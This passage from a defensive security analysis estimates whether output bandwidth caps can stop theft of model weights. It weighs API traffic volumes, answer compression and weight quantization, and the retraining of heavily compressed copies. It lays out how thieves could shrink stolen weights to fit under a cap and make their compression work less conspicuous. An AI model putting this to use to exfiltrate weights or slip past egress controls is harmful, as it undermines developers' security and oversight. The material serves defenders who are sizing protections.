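| OpenAI's API, late 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB |
| OpenAI's API, 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 4.3 TB |
| Google's API, early 2026 | 14.4 trillion | 2.9 TB |
| Google's API, April 2026 | 23 trillion | 4.6 TB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB |

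The last row comes from a monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens, about three times the total for mid-2025, so traffic grew much more slowly than the reader expected. Split across ten data centres, that row's traffic would be about 2 TB a day for each. Totals like this need caution because The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier one mostly reflected computing effort, not real use. The OpenAI figures, however, leave out ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025.

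Only the middle column comes from published counts. The share of output, the number of data centres and the division of output between models are guesses. Raising the share from 10% to 50% makes every figure in the last column five times larger. The division between models may matter most, because a company mainly needs to protect its best model, and cheaper models may produce much of the output.

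Even so, the new volumes are a problem for the strong form of Greenblatt's proposal, which requires everything a model ever sends out to total less than the model's own size. If a tenth of Google's tokens are output, the company passes his figure of 800 trillion output tokens in two and a half months, although that output comes from several models. Models also seem to be much smaller than 100 TB. If OpenAI's whole API ran on one 3 TB model, its answers, at an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, would total 27 GB a day and exceed the model's size in less than four months.

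### How a language model compresses text

Compression gives short codes to likely text and longer codes to unlikely text. A language model suits this task because it calculates a probability for each possible next token at every step. The developer can place a copy of a small model that would do little harm if stolen on each side of the cap. The copy inside compresses the answer and the copy outside restores it.

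The usual method, arithmetic coding, turns a whole passage into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the small model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 as they come up.

- Before the first token, the range runs from 0 to 1. The coder divides it among all possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the actual token gets the half from 0 to 0.5.
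- The second token gets 90% of that half, from 0 to 0.45.
- The third gets 80% of what remains, from 0 to 0.36.
- The fourth was a surprise to the model and gets only 5%, say the part from 0.342 to 0.36.

Any number in this last range identifies all four tokens. In binary, every number that starts with 0.010110 falls inside it, so the server sends the six digits 010110. The small model outside calculates the same probabilities, divides the range the same way and recovers the tokens one by one.

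A token with probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits. In this example the tokens add 1, 0.15, 0.32 and 4.32 bits, or 5.8 in total, with three quarters of that coming from the unlikely last token. Encoding all four as positions in a list of 100,000 tokens, without using probabilities, would take about 66 bits. An answer full of stock phrases therefore takes very few bits to send, and most of the traffic comes from names, figures and unusual ideas.

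Both copies must calculate exactly the same probabilities. This is difficult because differences in hardware, or in how a server groups its requests, can change the last decimal places. A tiny difference can make the outside copy pick a wrong token, and then everything after it is wrong too. Restarting the code at regular intervals can limit each error to one block of text.

An intruder can switch off the compression but gains nothing by doing so, because the cap limits the number of bits sent, whatever they contain, and uncompressed answers use it up sooner.

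### Measurements on chatbot answers

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic. The researchers sorted a large public collection of chatbot conversations into 50 topics. For ten of the topics, they trained an adapter for the openly available model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. They then compressed conversations they had kept out of the training.

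Mistral-7B alone compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size, and adding the adapter for the right topic lowered this to 0.09. An adapter for a wrong topic still gave 0.13 on average, probably because chatbot answers on different subjects resemble each other. In practice the server has to choose the adapter. A simple program that chose using only the customer's question achieved 0.10, although it identified the right topic just over half the time. Results on a second collection were similar.

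These averages combine topics that compress very differently. Using the right adapters instead of none improved compression from 0.28 to 0.10 for code and from 0.11 to 0.05 for role-play. Adapters therefore help most with code, which customers of the best models request often.

These ratios are relative to the size of the token numbers, which take about 15 bits each for Mistral. The 0.09 ratio therefore applies directly to the volumes in the table above, and would reduce OpenAI's 4.3 TB a day to about 390 GB. At that ratio, each token took about 1.4 bits, some 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. The common compression program gzip reached 0.44, but that is relative to the written-out text, which is roughly twice as large as the token numbers. Gzip therefore saves little compared with sending the token numbers.

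The text doesn't have to arrive word for word, since a customer can't know exactly what the model first wrote. Rinberg and colleagues tested ways to use this freedom with Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three models in their tests. Its answers to 90 competition mathematics problems compressed to a ratio of 0.073. Writing ten answers and sending the most compressible one took ten times the computation and lowered the ratio only to 0.063. Asking Opus to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible worked much better, giving 0.039, or 0.034 with the best of ten rewrites. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length, but the compressed size fell only by about half, because phrases they cut, like "Step 1", already compressed to almost nothing.

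Rewriting may save less on other tasks. It was tested only on mathematics and short programs, where a reader can often do without the explanation. Even then, a student who asked for help with a proof may want the long version. The researchers found that choosing the most compressible candidate did little harm to accuracy, but they didn't evaluate clarity or completeness.

### Ten bits instead of an answer

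The same researchers also tried a method that sends only ten bits per problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, drafts an answer to the customer's problem and writes ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten one-bit answers have to be sent out, because a copy of Haiku on Opus's side of the limit can reproduce the draft and the questions. A full Opus answer to one of the competition problems takes about 18,000 bits.

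Of the problems that Opus solved and Haiku originally didn't, the method recovered 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. To find out how much Opus contributed, the researchers repeated the experiment with Haiku answering its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% |
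| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, which needs no data from inside the cap. Geometry is the clearest exception. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku solved nearly as many of them without help. Rinberg found a similar pattern in the transcripts. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so it corrected nothing.

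Results improved on some of the harder tests when Opus also wrote the questions, with the share rising to 52% on short programs and 13% on expert questions. This suggests that small models may get more out of the method as they learn to ask better questions. Asking 100 questions instead of ten hardly helped.

A company couldn't use this method for its customers yet. More than a quarter of the problems stayed unsolved on the test where it worked best, and more than half did on most tests. In those cases the customer would pay for the large model and receive the small model's mistake, perhaps without any warning. Opus could also consult the correct answers, which a real service doesn't have. Some information also doesn't fit into answers to a few yes/no questions. If the small model can't calculate the square root of 17, for example, asking about its method this way won't produce the digits.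 Nobody has tested the method on advice or creative writing, where there may be no single right answer to check.

Rinberg proposed a fallback: if the large model detects that the small one has failed, the server sends the full answer, compressed as usual. This would make the method safer but limit the saving. If ten bits were enough for 30% of answers and the rest compressed to 0.09 as before, total traffic would fall by only about 30%. To lower the cap, a developer needs a method that saves a moderate amount on nearly every answer.

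### Room for busy hours and growth

The cap also needs headroom for busy hours. Token bucket rate limiting, a common technique, allows short bursts while still limiting the daily total. The "tokens" here are permissions to send data, which build up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum.

Suppose answers average 90 GB a day but reach 3 MB per second in the busiest hour. A fixed limit of 3 MB per second would let 259 GB out in a day. A developer could instead set a sending allowance that grows by 1.25 MB per second, with up to 10 GB of unused allowance held in reserve. The busiest hour would use 10.8 GB, of which 4.5 GB comes from new allowance and 6.3 GB from the reserve. Over a full day, at most 118 GB could leave, less than half of what the fixed limit allows.

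One reader objected that the thief in Rinberg's estimate used the whole cap, which would block every customer's answer, and that somebody would notice if all requests to OpenAI failed for a day. The thief's realistic share depends on the spare capacity and on how long an obvious attack could continue. Rinberg agreed and guessed that the spare capacity needed was of the same order of magnitude as the traffic itself.

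Traffic growth uses up headroom quickly. Google's API traffic rose by 43% in one quarter, from 7 to 10 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, a cap set 20% above average traffic would be too low within seven weeks. A shift in demand from conversation to code can have a similar effect, since code takes more bits per token. The developer then has to raise the cap, compress better or turn customers away, and under commercial pressure raising the cap is probably the easiest.

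### Pictures, sound and video

Text is by far the smallest thing that customers request. A thousand-token answer compressed to 0.09 of its original size is about 180 bytes. An ordinary compressed picture of 1 MB is the size of more than 5,000 such answers, and ten seconds of video at 5 megabits per second is the size of about 35,000. Speech is smaller, but a minute of it at a modest 24 kilobits per second is 180 KB. The 150 or so words spoken in that minute would compress to about 40 bytes as text.

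Even a small share of answers containing media can determine how low the limit can go. Rinberg's 1 TB of text a day corresponds to 500 million answers of a thousand tokens each, and would compress to 90 GB. If 1% of those answers included a 1 MB picture, the pictures would add 5 TB a day and would hardly shrink further, because picture files are already compressed.

The developer can avoid much of this by producing the media outside the cap. The protected model writes a description of the picture, and a separate, less sensitive model on other servers turns it into an image. Similarly, the protected model can send text for a speech program to read aloud, or code that draws a chart.

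This is harder when one model produces text, pictures and sound together, because the qualities customers want may depend on the protected weights. Even then, the model may not have to send a finished picture. If it composes an image from 1,000 tokens with 8,192 possible values each, the tokens take up 13,000 bits, or about 1.6 KB. A small decoder outside can then turn them into a picture, if the developer is willing to expose the decoder. Video needs many more tokens, and a company that sells a lot of it would probably do better to run the video model on separate servers with a higher cap.

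## Shrinking the weights with quantization and lossless compression

A thief can reduce the payload by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Lossless compression shortens the file without changing the weights. Quantization rounds the weights, which saves far more but makes the model worse, slightly or severely depending on how many bits remain.

### Redundant bits in 16-bit weights

Most 16-bit models use a number format called BFloat16, which works like scientific notation with powers of two. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two) and seven hold the mantissa (the digits after the point). The weight 0.15625, for example, is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent is −3 and its mantissa holds the .25.

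Eight exponent bits cover numbers from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but nearly all the weights of a trained model are small numbers of similar size. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents appeared in the weights of the language models they examined. In *ZipServ*'s (2026) measurements, the three most common exponents accounted for more than 67% of the weights, and the top seven for over 95%.

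A compression program can therefore give short codes to common exponents and long codes to rare ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information on average. The sign and mantissa are close to random and hardly compress. A 16-bit weight thus needs at least 10.6 bits on average (1 for the sign, 2.6 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa), about a third less than its original size.

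Their format, DFloat11, comes close to this minimum. It reduced Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, or about 10.9 bits per parameter, and the model's output stayed bit-for-bit identical. Later work has found little more to remove. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured 2.7 to 3.3 bits of information per exponent in another set of models. Coding up to four exponents together lowered this by at most 0.43 bits, which is less than 3% of a 16-bit weight.

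The saving is much smaller for weights already stored at 8 bits. A common 8-bit format has only four exponent bits, so if the exponent carries 2 to 3 bits of information, only 1 or 2 bits are redundant. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 9.8% to 14.8% on five 8-bit language models, the largest of which had 671 billion parameters. The paper also derives a theoretical limit of 4.67 bits per weight, but this assumes a one-bit mantissa. Most 8-bit weights have three mantissa bits and could not shrink that far without losing precision.

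*Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports a much larger saving for 8-bit weights, shrinking files to between 55% and 70% of their original size. That result comes from individual parts of models, while Yang and colleagues compressed whole models, so their figure is probably the better guide. The difference matters little to a defender, because even the 55% figure means 4.4 bits per weight, and a thief can reach about the same size by rounding the weights to 4 bits, which usually does little damage to a large model.

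Weights rounded to 4 bits have almost no redundancy left. If the weights follow a bell curve, a rough calculation gives a further lossless saving of 5 to 10%, depending on how the format spaces its 16 possible values. The 30% saving for 16-bit weights therefore doesn't apply to these weights.

### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list, called a codebook, and stores only the value's position in the list. The list can have 16 values with 4 bits per weight, but only 4 values with 2 bits. Because weights in different parts of a model differ in size, the program first divides them into small groups and gives each group its own scale factor, which stretches the list to fit its weights.

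For example, the largest weight in a group of eight might be 0.42. A simple 4-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, which leaves one of the 16 codes unused. The scale factor is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06. To store the weight 0.20, the program divides it by 0.06, gets 3.33 and stores 3. When the model runs, the software multiplies 3 by 0.06 and gets 0.18, a rounding error of 0.02.

A 2-bit version could use the four numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3 with a scale factor of 0.14. The only possible weights are then −0.42, −0.14, 0.14 and 0.42.

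| Original weight | Restored from 4 bits | Error | Restored from 2 bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| −0.35 | −0.36 | 0.01 | −0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

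The average error is 0.0125 at 4 bits and 0.0625 at 2 bits, five times as large. These errors matter because they affect the model's calculations, which multiply weights by inputs and add up the results. If all eight inputs are 1, the original weights add up to 0.06. The 4-bit weights also add up to exactly 0.06, because their errors happen to cancel out, but the 2-bit weights add up to 0.28.

The scale factors also take up space. If each one uses 16 bits, the eight weights need 32 + 16 = 48 bits in the 4-bit version, or 6 bits per weight. The 2-bit version needs 4 bits per weight. Real formats use larger groups to spread this cost:

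- When 128 weights share a 16-bit scale factor, "4-bit" weights take up 4.125 bits each.
- In the MXFP4 format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale factor, which makes 4.25 bits each.
- The Q4_K format, popular for running models on personal computers, has two levels of scales and offsets. From the layout in *QATFactory* (2026), it comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

Larger groups save space but are more vulnerable to unusually large weights. If the first weight in the example were 4.2 instead of 0.42, the 4-bit scale factor would rise to 0.6, and six of the other seven weights would round to zero.

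Better methods round each weight based on the effect on the model's calculations. In the 2-bit example, the weight 0.01 could be rounded down to −0.14 instead of up to 0.14. Its error would increase from 0.13 to 0.15, but the sum would change from 0.28 to 0.00, which is much closer to the correct 0.06. A real program makes such choices for billions of weights, using sample texts to estimate typical inputs.

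*GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh et al., 2026) divides these methods into two waves. The first, including GPTQ and AWQ, rounds each weight separately and loses accuracy below 3 or 4 bits. The second, including AQLM and QTIP, encodes several weights together, which works better at 2 and 3 bits but is difficult to apply to very large models. The paper's own method, also called GSQ, gives each weight its own code, like the first wave, but searches more thoroughly for a good combination of codes.

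### Current open models and their sizes

Developers often quantize large models before releasing them. *Kimi K3*, the model card of the largest model in the table below, lists 2.8 trillion parameters with weights in MXFP4. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3's developer used quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, which means the model calculates with rounded weights during training so it can adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4-Pro model at 4 bits and most other weights at 8 bits. It released the base version, which has not had the later stages of training, at 8 bits.

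Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. For each token, Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so the server must hold all of them, and a thief who wants the complete model must copy the full set. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) lists recent open models of this type at about 750 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with 32 to 104 billion in use for each token.

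| Model | Parameters | Precision as released | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 bits | about 1.5 TB* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | mostly 8 bits | about 1.6 TB* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 bits for experts, mostly 8 for the rest | over 800 GB* |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 bits | 595 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | 8 bits | about 670 GB* |
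| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 bits | 812 GB |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 16 bits, also available at 4 | 758 GB at 16 bits |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4 bits for experts, mostly 8 for the rest | over 142 GB* |

*Calculated from the number of parameters and the precision. The other sizes are published figures.

Kimi-K2.5 takes up about 4.8 bits per parameter, although its developer released it as a 4-bit model. Scale factors explain part of the difference, and developers usually leave some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. For example, in one of the 4-bit models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the experts use 4 bits, the attention layers use 8, and the small networks that choose the experts use 16.

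Developers of closed models rarely publish the precision they use. A company may also have larger copies from training, but a thief needs only the smallest useful one, so the company should start its estimate of the payload from the smallest copy on any of its servers.

### Accuracy at 4 bits

Storing weights in 4 bits barely lowers large models' scores on standard tests. *K2-Horizon* compared three 4-bit versions of its 375-billion-parameter model with the 16-bit original. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with intermediate results also rounded to 4 bits, fell by 0.07 points with them at 8 bits, and rose by 0.75 points with them at 16 bits. A stolen file contains only the weights, so the thief could keep the intermediate results at higher precision and avoid most of the loss.

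Quantization degrades small models more. In the same family, the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not lower the 32-billion-parameter model's score, but it lowered the 7-billion model's by 2.1 points and the 3.7-billion model's by 6.9.

A small average loss can hide a larger loss on one kind of task. When Lee and colleagues converted Qwen3.5-397B to a 4-bit format, its average on six tests fell only from 80.3 to 79.0, but its score on school mathematics fell from 85.1 to 78.9. Kimi-K2.5 lost only half a point on average, but its developer had already released it at 4 bits, so this result probably reflects the loss from changing one 4-bit format to another. NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the same problem. NVIDIA's 4-bit version scored 89.33% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 89.49% for a reference it labelled 8-bit, but the model DeepSeek released already had 4-bit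 experts.

### Long reasoning and agents

A model that reasons for thousands of tokens has more opportunities to go wrong, because a small early mistake can affect every later step. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with several rounding methods. The table gives the results on a 2025 mathematics competition, with the range across methods.

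| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87% | 83–87% | 63–83% |
| Phi-4 14B | 73% | 53–60% | 33–50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 50–80% | 20–63% |

The competition has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the larger losses at 3 bits are hard to dismiss. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B solved one fewer problem with the best method and seven fewer with the worst. On three general tests of knowledge and common sense, no 3-bit model lost more than 4.3 points on average. A developer who looked only at such tests would overestimate how useful a 3-bit copy is for difficult work.

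Quantized models also tended to reason for longer. With GPTQ, Qwen3-30B wrote 4% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits and 19% more at 3 bits. With another method, the increase at 3 bits was 60%. Longer reasoning uses more computing time after the theft, but it doesn't affect how much data the thief has to transfer.

For AI agents, which use tools over many steps, the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, giving them a tool for running their programs. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. But the largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 13.9% of the problems to 10.7% with AWQ, a drop of almost a quarter. The models all solved so few problems that the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of this size.

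In the same experiment, quantization changed how the model solved problems in ways the final scores don't show. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after testing its program. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after testing its program. Running code gave the quantized model a chance to correct its mistakes.

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), an agent that handled simulated telecom customers got about the same overall score at 4 bits as at 16, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allows ten failed calls per conversation, so most of these mistakes did not affect the result. They could matter more in a job where a wrong action can't be undone.

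Other work found larger losses on realistic tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues measured a drop of 1% to 3% in planning and tool use at 4 bits, but 10% to 15% in real-world applications. Such results can depend heavily on the details of the test. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the rate at which one small model recovered from tool failures ranged from 50 points lower to 35 points higher at 8 bits than at 4 bits, depending on the prompt.

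It seems safest for a defender to assume that a 4-bit copy of a large model is nearly as dangerous as the original. Even a loss of 10% to 15% would leave a thief with most of what they wanted.

### Three bits and fewer

Below 4 bits, losses grow quickly, and the choice of method matters more. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives detailed results for Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with about 47 billion parameters, at a series of bit widths. The versions at 2.5 bits and below give more bits to the experts most sensitive to rounding. MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

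| Bits per expert parameter | Memory | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 67.9% |
| 3 | 19.3 GB | 64.8% |
| 2.5 | 16.1 GB | 58.2% |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 50.3% |
| 1.75 | 11.7 GB | 44.8% |

Going from 16 to 3 bits saves 77.5 GB and loses 3 points, while going from 3 to 2 bits saves only another 6.2 GB and loses more than 14 points. A thief with a fast enough connection would have little reason to accept that second loss, but under a strict bandwidth limit it might be worth making the payload a third smaller.

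Smaller models can fail almost completely at 2 bits. In *GEMQ* (2026), the MMLU score of the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 54.9% to 47.4% at 2.5 bits and to 28.6% at 2 bits, barely better than guessing. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model using tools in Polish did about equally well from 8 bits down to 3, then collapsed at 2.

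The methods are still improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 2-bit method in *D²Quant* (2026) averaged 51.0% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 44.0% for GPTQ. Dadgarnia and colleagues applied GSQ to an existing 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B and raised its average on three harder tests from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the file format. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, GSQ was about as accurate as QTIP at 3 bits and 1.7 points behind it at 2 bits.

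The results for the largest models are more worrying for a defender. Lee and colleagues set half of the expert weights to zero and stored the rest at 4 bits. Their program chose which weights to keep and how to round them together, so that each expert's output stayed as close as possible to the original. The storage works out as follows:

- Half the weights at 4 bits each come to 2 bits per parameter.
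- An 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights adds 0.25 bits.
- A record of which weights are zero adds at least 0.32 bits, because each group of eight weights has six possible patterns.

The total is about 2.6 bits per expert parameter. At this size, Kimi-K2.5 kept 96% of its original average on six tests, compared with 91% for the best earlier method. The smaller Qwen3.5-397B kept 94%, but its score on school mathematics fell from 85% to 72%. Both models also rounded their intermediate results to 4 bits, which a thief would not have to do. But the six tests use short questions, and results on long reasoning suggest the copies would do worse on harder work.

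This experiment also shows that training or releasing a model at 4 bits doesn't prevent further compression, since Kimi-K2.5 started at that precision. People already compress such models outside research. For example, anyone can download *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. At exactly 2.5 bits per parameter, it would take up 875 GB.

Ordinary quantization has had little success below 2 bits per weight. A weight that can take only three values (−1, 0 or 1 times the scale factor) needs about 1.58 bits. Dadgarnia and colleagues found that GSQ at this size beat older single-weight methods at 2 bits, but those methods had already lost a lot of accuracy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested AQLM on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B, which scored 34% on MMLU at 1.52 bits per weight. Their own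 method compresses the weights further by relying on later retraining.

Quantization alone can probably shrink a trillion-parameter model to about 2.5 bits per parameter and still leave a broadly useful copy. For a model with a few tens of billions of parameters, the limit is probably closer to 3 bits. These estimates come from general tests, and a dangerous skill may survive quantization better or worse than the average skill. A developer can check this by quantizing its own model and repeating its safety tests on the smaller copies.

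### Sixteen times smaller, counted from what?

Brown and colleagues describe compressing models 16-fold and suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for one larger model. Both ratios are relative to weights stored at 16 bits per parameter, so they correspond to 1 bit and 0.1 bits per parameter. The experiment behind the first figure actually produced a copy with 1.15 bits per parameter, a compression of about 14-fold.

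A model already stored at 4 bits needs to shrink only fourfold to reach 1 bit per parameter. The table shows this for a model with one trillion parameters and excludes the small amount of space that scale factors take up in the original file.

| Precision of the stored file | File size | Reduction needed to reach 2.5 bits (313 GB) | Reduction needed to reach 1 bit (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 6.4 times | 16 times |
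| 8 bits | 1 TB | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.6 times | 4 times |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 1 bit per parameter the payload would be 350 GB. The ratio of 16 does not apply to the model's file of about 1.5 TB, because that file already averages only about 4.3 bits per parameter. Dividing its size by 16 gives 93 GB, or 0.27 bits per parameter, which would make a theft look almost four times as fast as it is.

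RAND's advice to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one is also much more cautious for a model already stored at fewer bits per parameter. A tenth of the file is 1.6 bits per parameter for a model stored at 16 bits and 0.4 bits for one stored at 4 bits.

It is safer to calculate the payload from the total number of parameters and the bits per parameter in the stolen copy than to rely on the file size.

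By this calculation, a developer gains no protection from storing its model at higher precision, because the thief can round the weights before sending them. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 812 GB as released, and Kimi-K2.5 takes up 595 GB. Rounded to 2.5 bits per parameter, Llama would be 127 GB and Kimi 313 GB, so Kimi would take about two and a half times as long to steal.

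## Repairing a heavily compressed copy by further training

A thief can steal a copy compressed so heavily that it barely works, then repair it by training it further. This recovery training runs on the thief's own machines, where no bandwidth cap applies. It may let the thief compress the weights well below the 2 or 3 bits per parameter at which ordinary quantization breaks down.

A company that compresses a model to serve customers must keep it small, because the saving comes from using less memory for every answer. It can retrain the model, but only within the rounded values. A thief needs the file to be small only while sending it out under the bandwidth cap, and can then expand it back to 16 bits per parameter and let training change every weight.

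The thief still has to compress the weights on the developer's machines. Brown and colleagues noted that their method takes computing power and storage on the servers the thief has broken into, and that security staff might notice this use. A thief could make it less conspicuous by working more slowly. The repair raises the thief's costs, but it happens out of the developer's sight, so it gives the developer no extra time to detect the theft.

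### Compressing whole groups of weights

In ordinary quantization, a codebook usually lists values for single weights, but Brown and colleagues used codebooks that list patterns for groups of weights. For example, a program could cut a layer into groups of eight weights, find 256 typical patterns, and replace each group with the number of the closest pattern. A number from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, so this works out to 1 bit per weight. With groups of 16 and the same number of patterns, it would be half a bit. The codebook takes up very little extra space because millions of weights share it.

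The researchers found the patterns by clustering similar groups and averaging each cluster. They repeated this on the remaining errors for up to four rounds and added a scale factor for each group. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also reports that codebooks built by clustering work better than evenly spaced values at low bit widths.

A result from information theory gives a rough idea of the damage. If the weights were independent of each other and followed a bell curve, even the best possible compression would lose at least this share of their variance (a measure of how widely the weights are spread):

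share of variance lost = 2^(−2 × bits per parameter)

This comes to 6% at 2 bits, 25% at 1 bit and 50% at half a bit. Real weights have some structure that a program can use to do better, but at around 1 bit the copy has still lost a lot of detail.

To repair the copies, the researchers expanded them to full size and trained them on RedPajama, a public collection of text, and then on Magpie, a public set of instructions and answers. They used 1 billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 50 million for the larger Qwen2-7B. The table shows MMLU scores for their copies and for AQLM, their baseline quantization method.

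| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed, then retrained | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5%) | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5%) | about 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |

At 1.15 bits, AQLM left the smaller model no better than guessing, while the retrained copy came within 1.6 points of the original. The retrained copy's advantage shrinks with more bits, and the two methods are almost equal on the 7B model from 2.26 bits upwards. The comparison uses AQLM as an ordinary way to run compressed models, apparently without the same further training, so much of the difference at low bit widths may come from the training rather than the codebooks.

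Models with random weights scored 25.6% and 27.4% after the same training. The training data alone therefore could not have taught the models what they needed for the test, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. But the researchers did not test the original models after the same training, so some of the remaining loss may come from the new data rather than the compression.

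The copies lost more when measured on predicting ordinary web text. The average prediction loss was 3.28 for the small model and 3.69 for its 1.15-bit copy, which means the copy typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. The 1.5-bit copy of the 7B model typically gave it about half the probability that the original 7B model did.

That 7B copy also scored lower on MMLU than the intact 1.5B model, which anyone can download. A thief has little use for a damaged copy of a leading model if a free model is better, so the repaired copy has to beat the best open models, not just random guessing.

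### The claim of 16 to 100 times

In their abstract, Brown and colleagues claim "16× to 100× compression with minimal trade-offs". In an earlier workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed only up to 16×. The evidence is reasonable for 16× but weak for 100×.

The 16-fold figure comes from the 1.15-bit copy of the 1.5B model, which lost little on MMLU but more on text prediction. The 7B model lost 22 points at about 1.5 bits, only an 11-fold reduction. However, its recovery training used a twentieth as many tokens, or about a ninetieth as many per parameter, and longer training might have closed much of the gap. The two results therefore don't show whether larger models are harder or easier to repair.

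A reduction of 100 times would mean 0.16 bits per parameter. The smallest copy tested on MMLU had 0.58 bits per parameter, about 28 times smaller than the original, and scored 8 points lower. Below 0.58 bits, the researchers measured how well the Pythia family of small research models predicted text after compression and further training. According to the graph's caption, results for the smallest of these models worsened sharply below about 0.5 to 0.6 bits, but the main text gives the turning point as about 0.1 bits.

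The suggested 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter, is for Meta's Llama-3-70B. For this model, the researchers only compared the restored weights with the originals and found a small average squared error. They didn't have the resources to test what the compressed model could do.

A small squared error can be misleading because it depends on the size of the weights. If a typical weight is 0.02, replacing every weight with zero destroys the model but gives an average squared error of only 0.0004. If a typical weight is 0.1, the error is 25 times as large, though the model is equally useless. Larger models tend to have smaller weights, so they can look easier to compress on this measure even if they aren't. By the formula above, compression to 0.1 bits per weight would lose at least 87% of the variance unless the weights contain a great deal of hidden structure. The results on lossless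 compression give no sign of that much structure.

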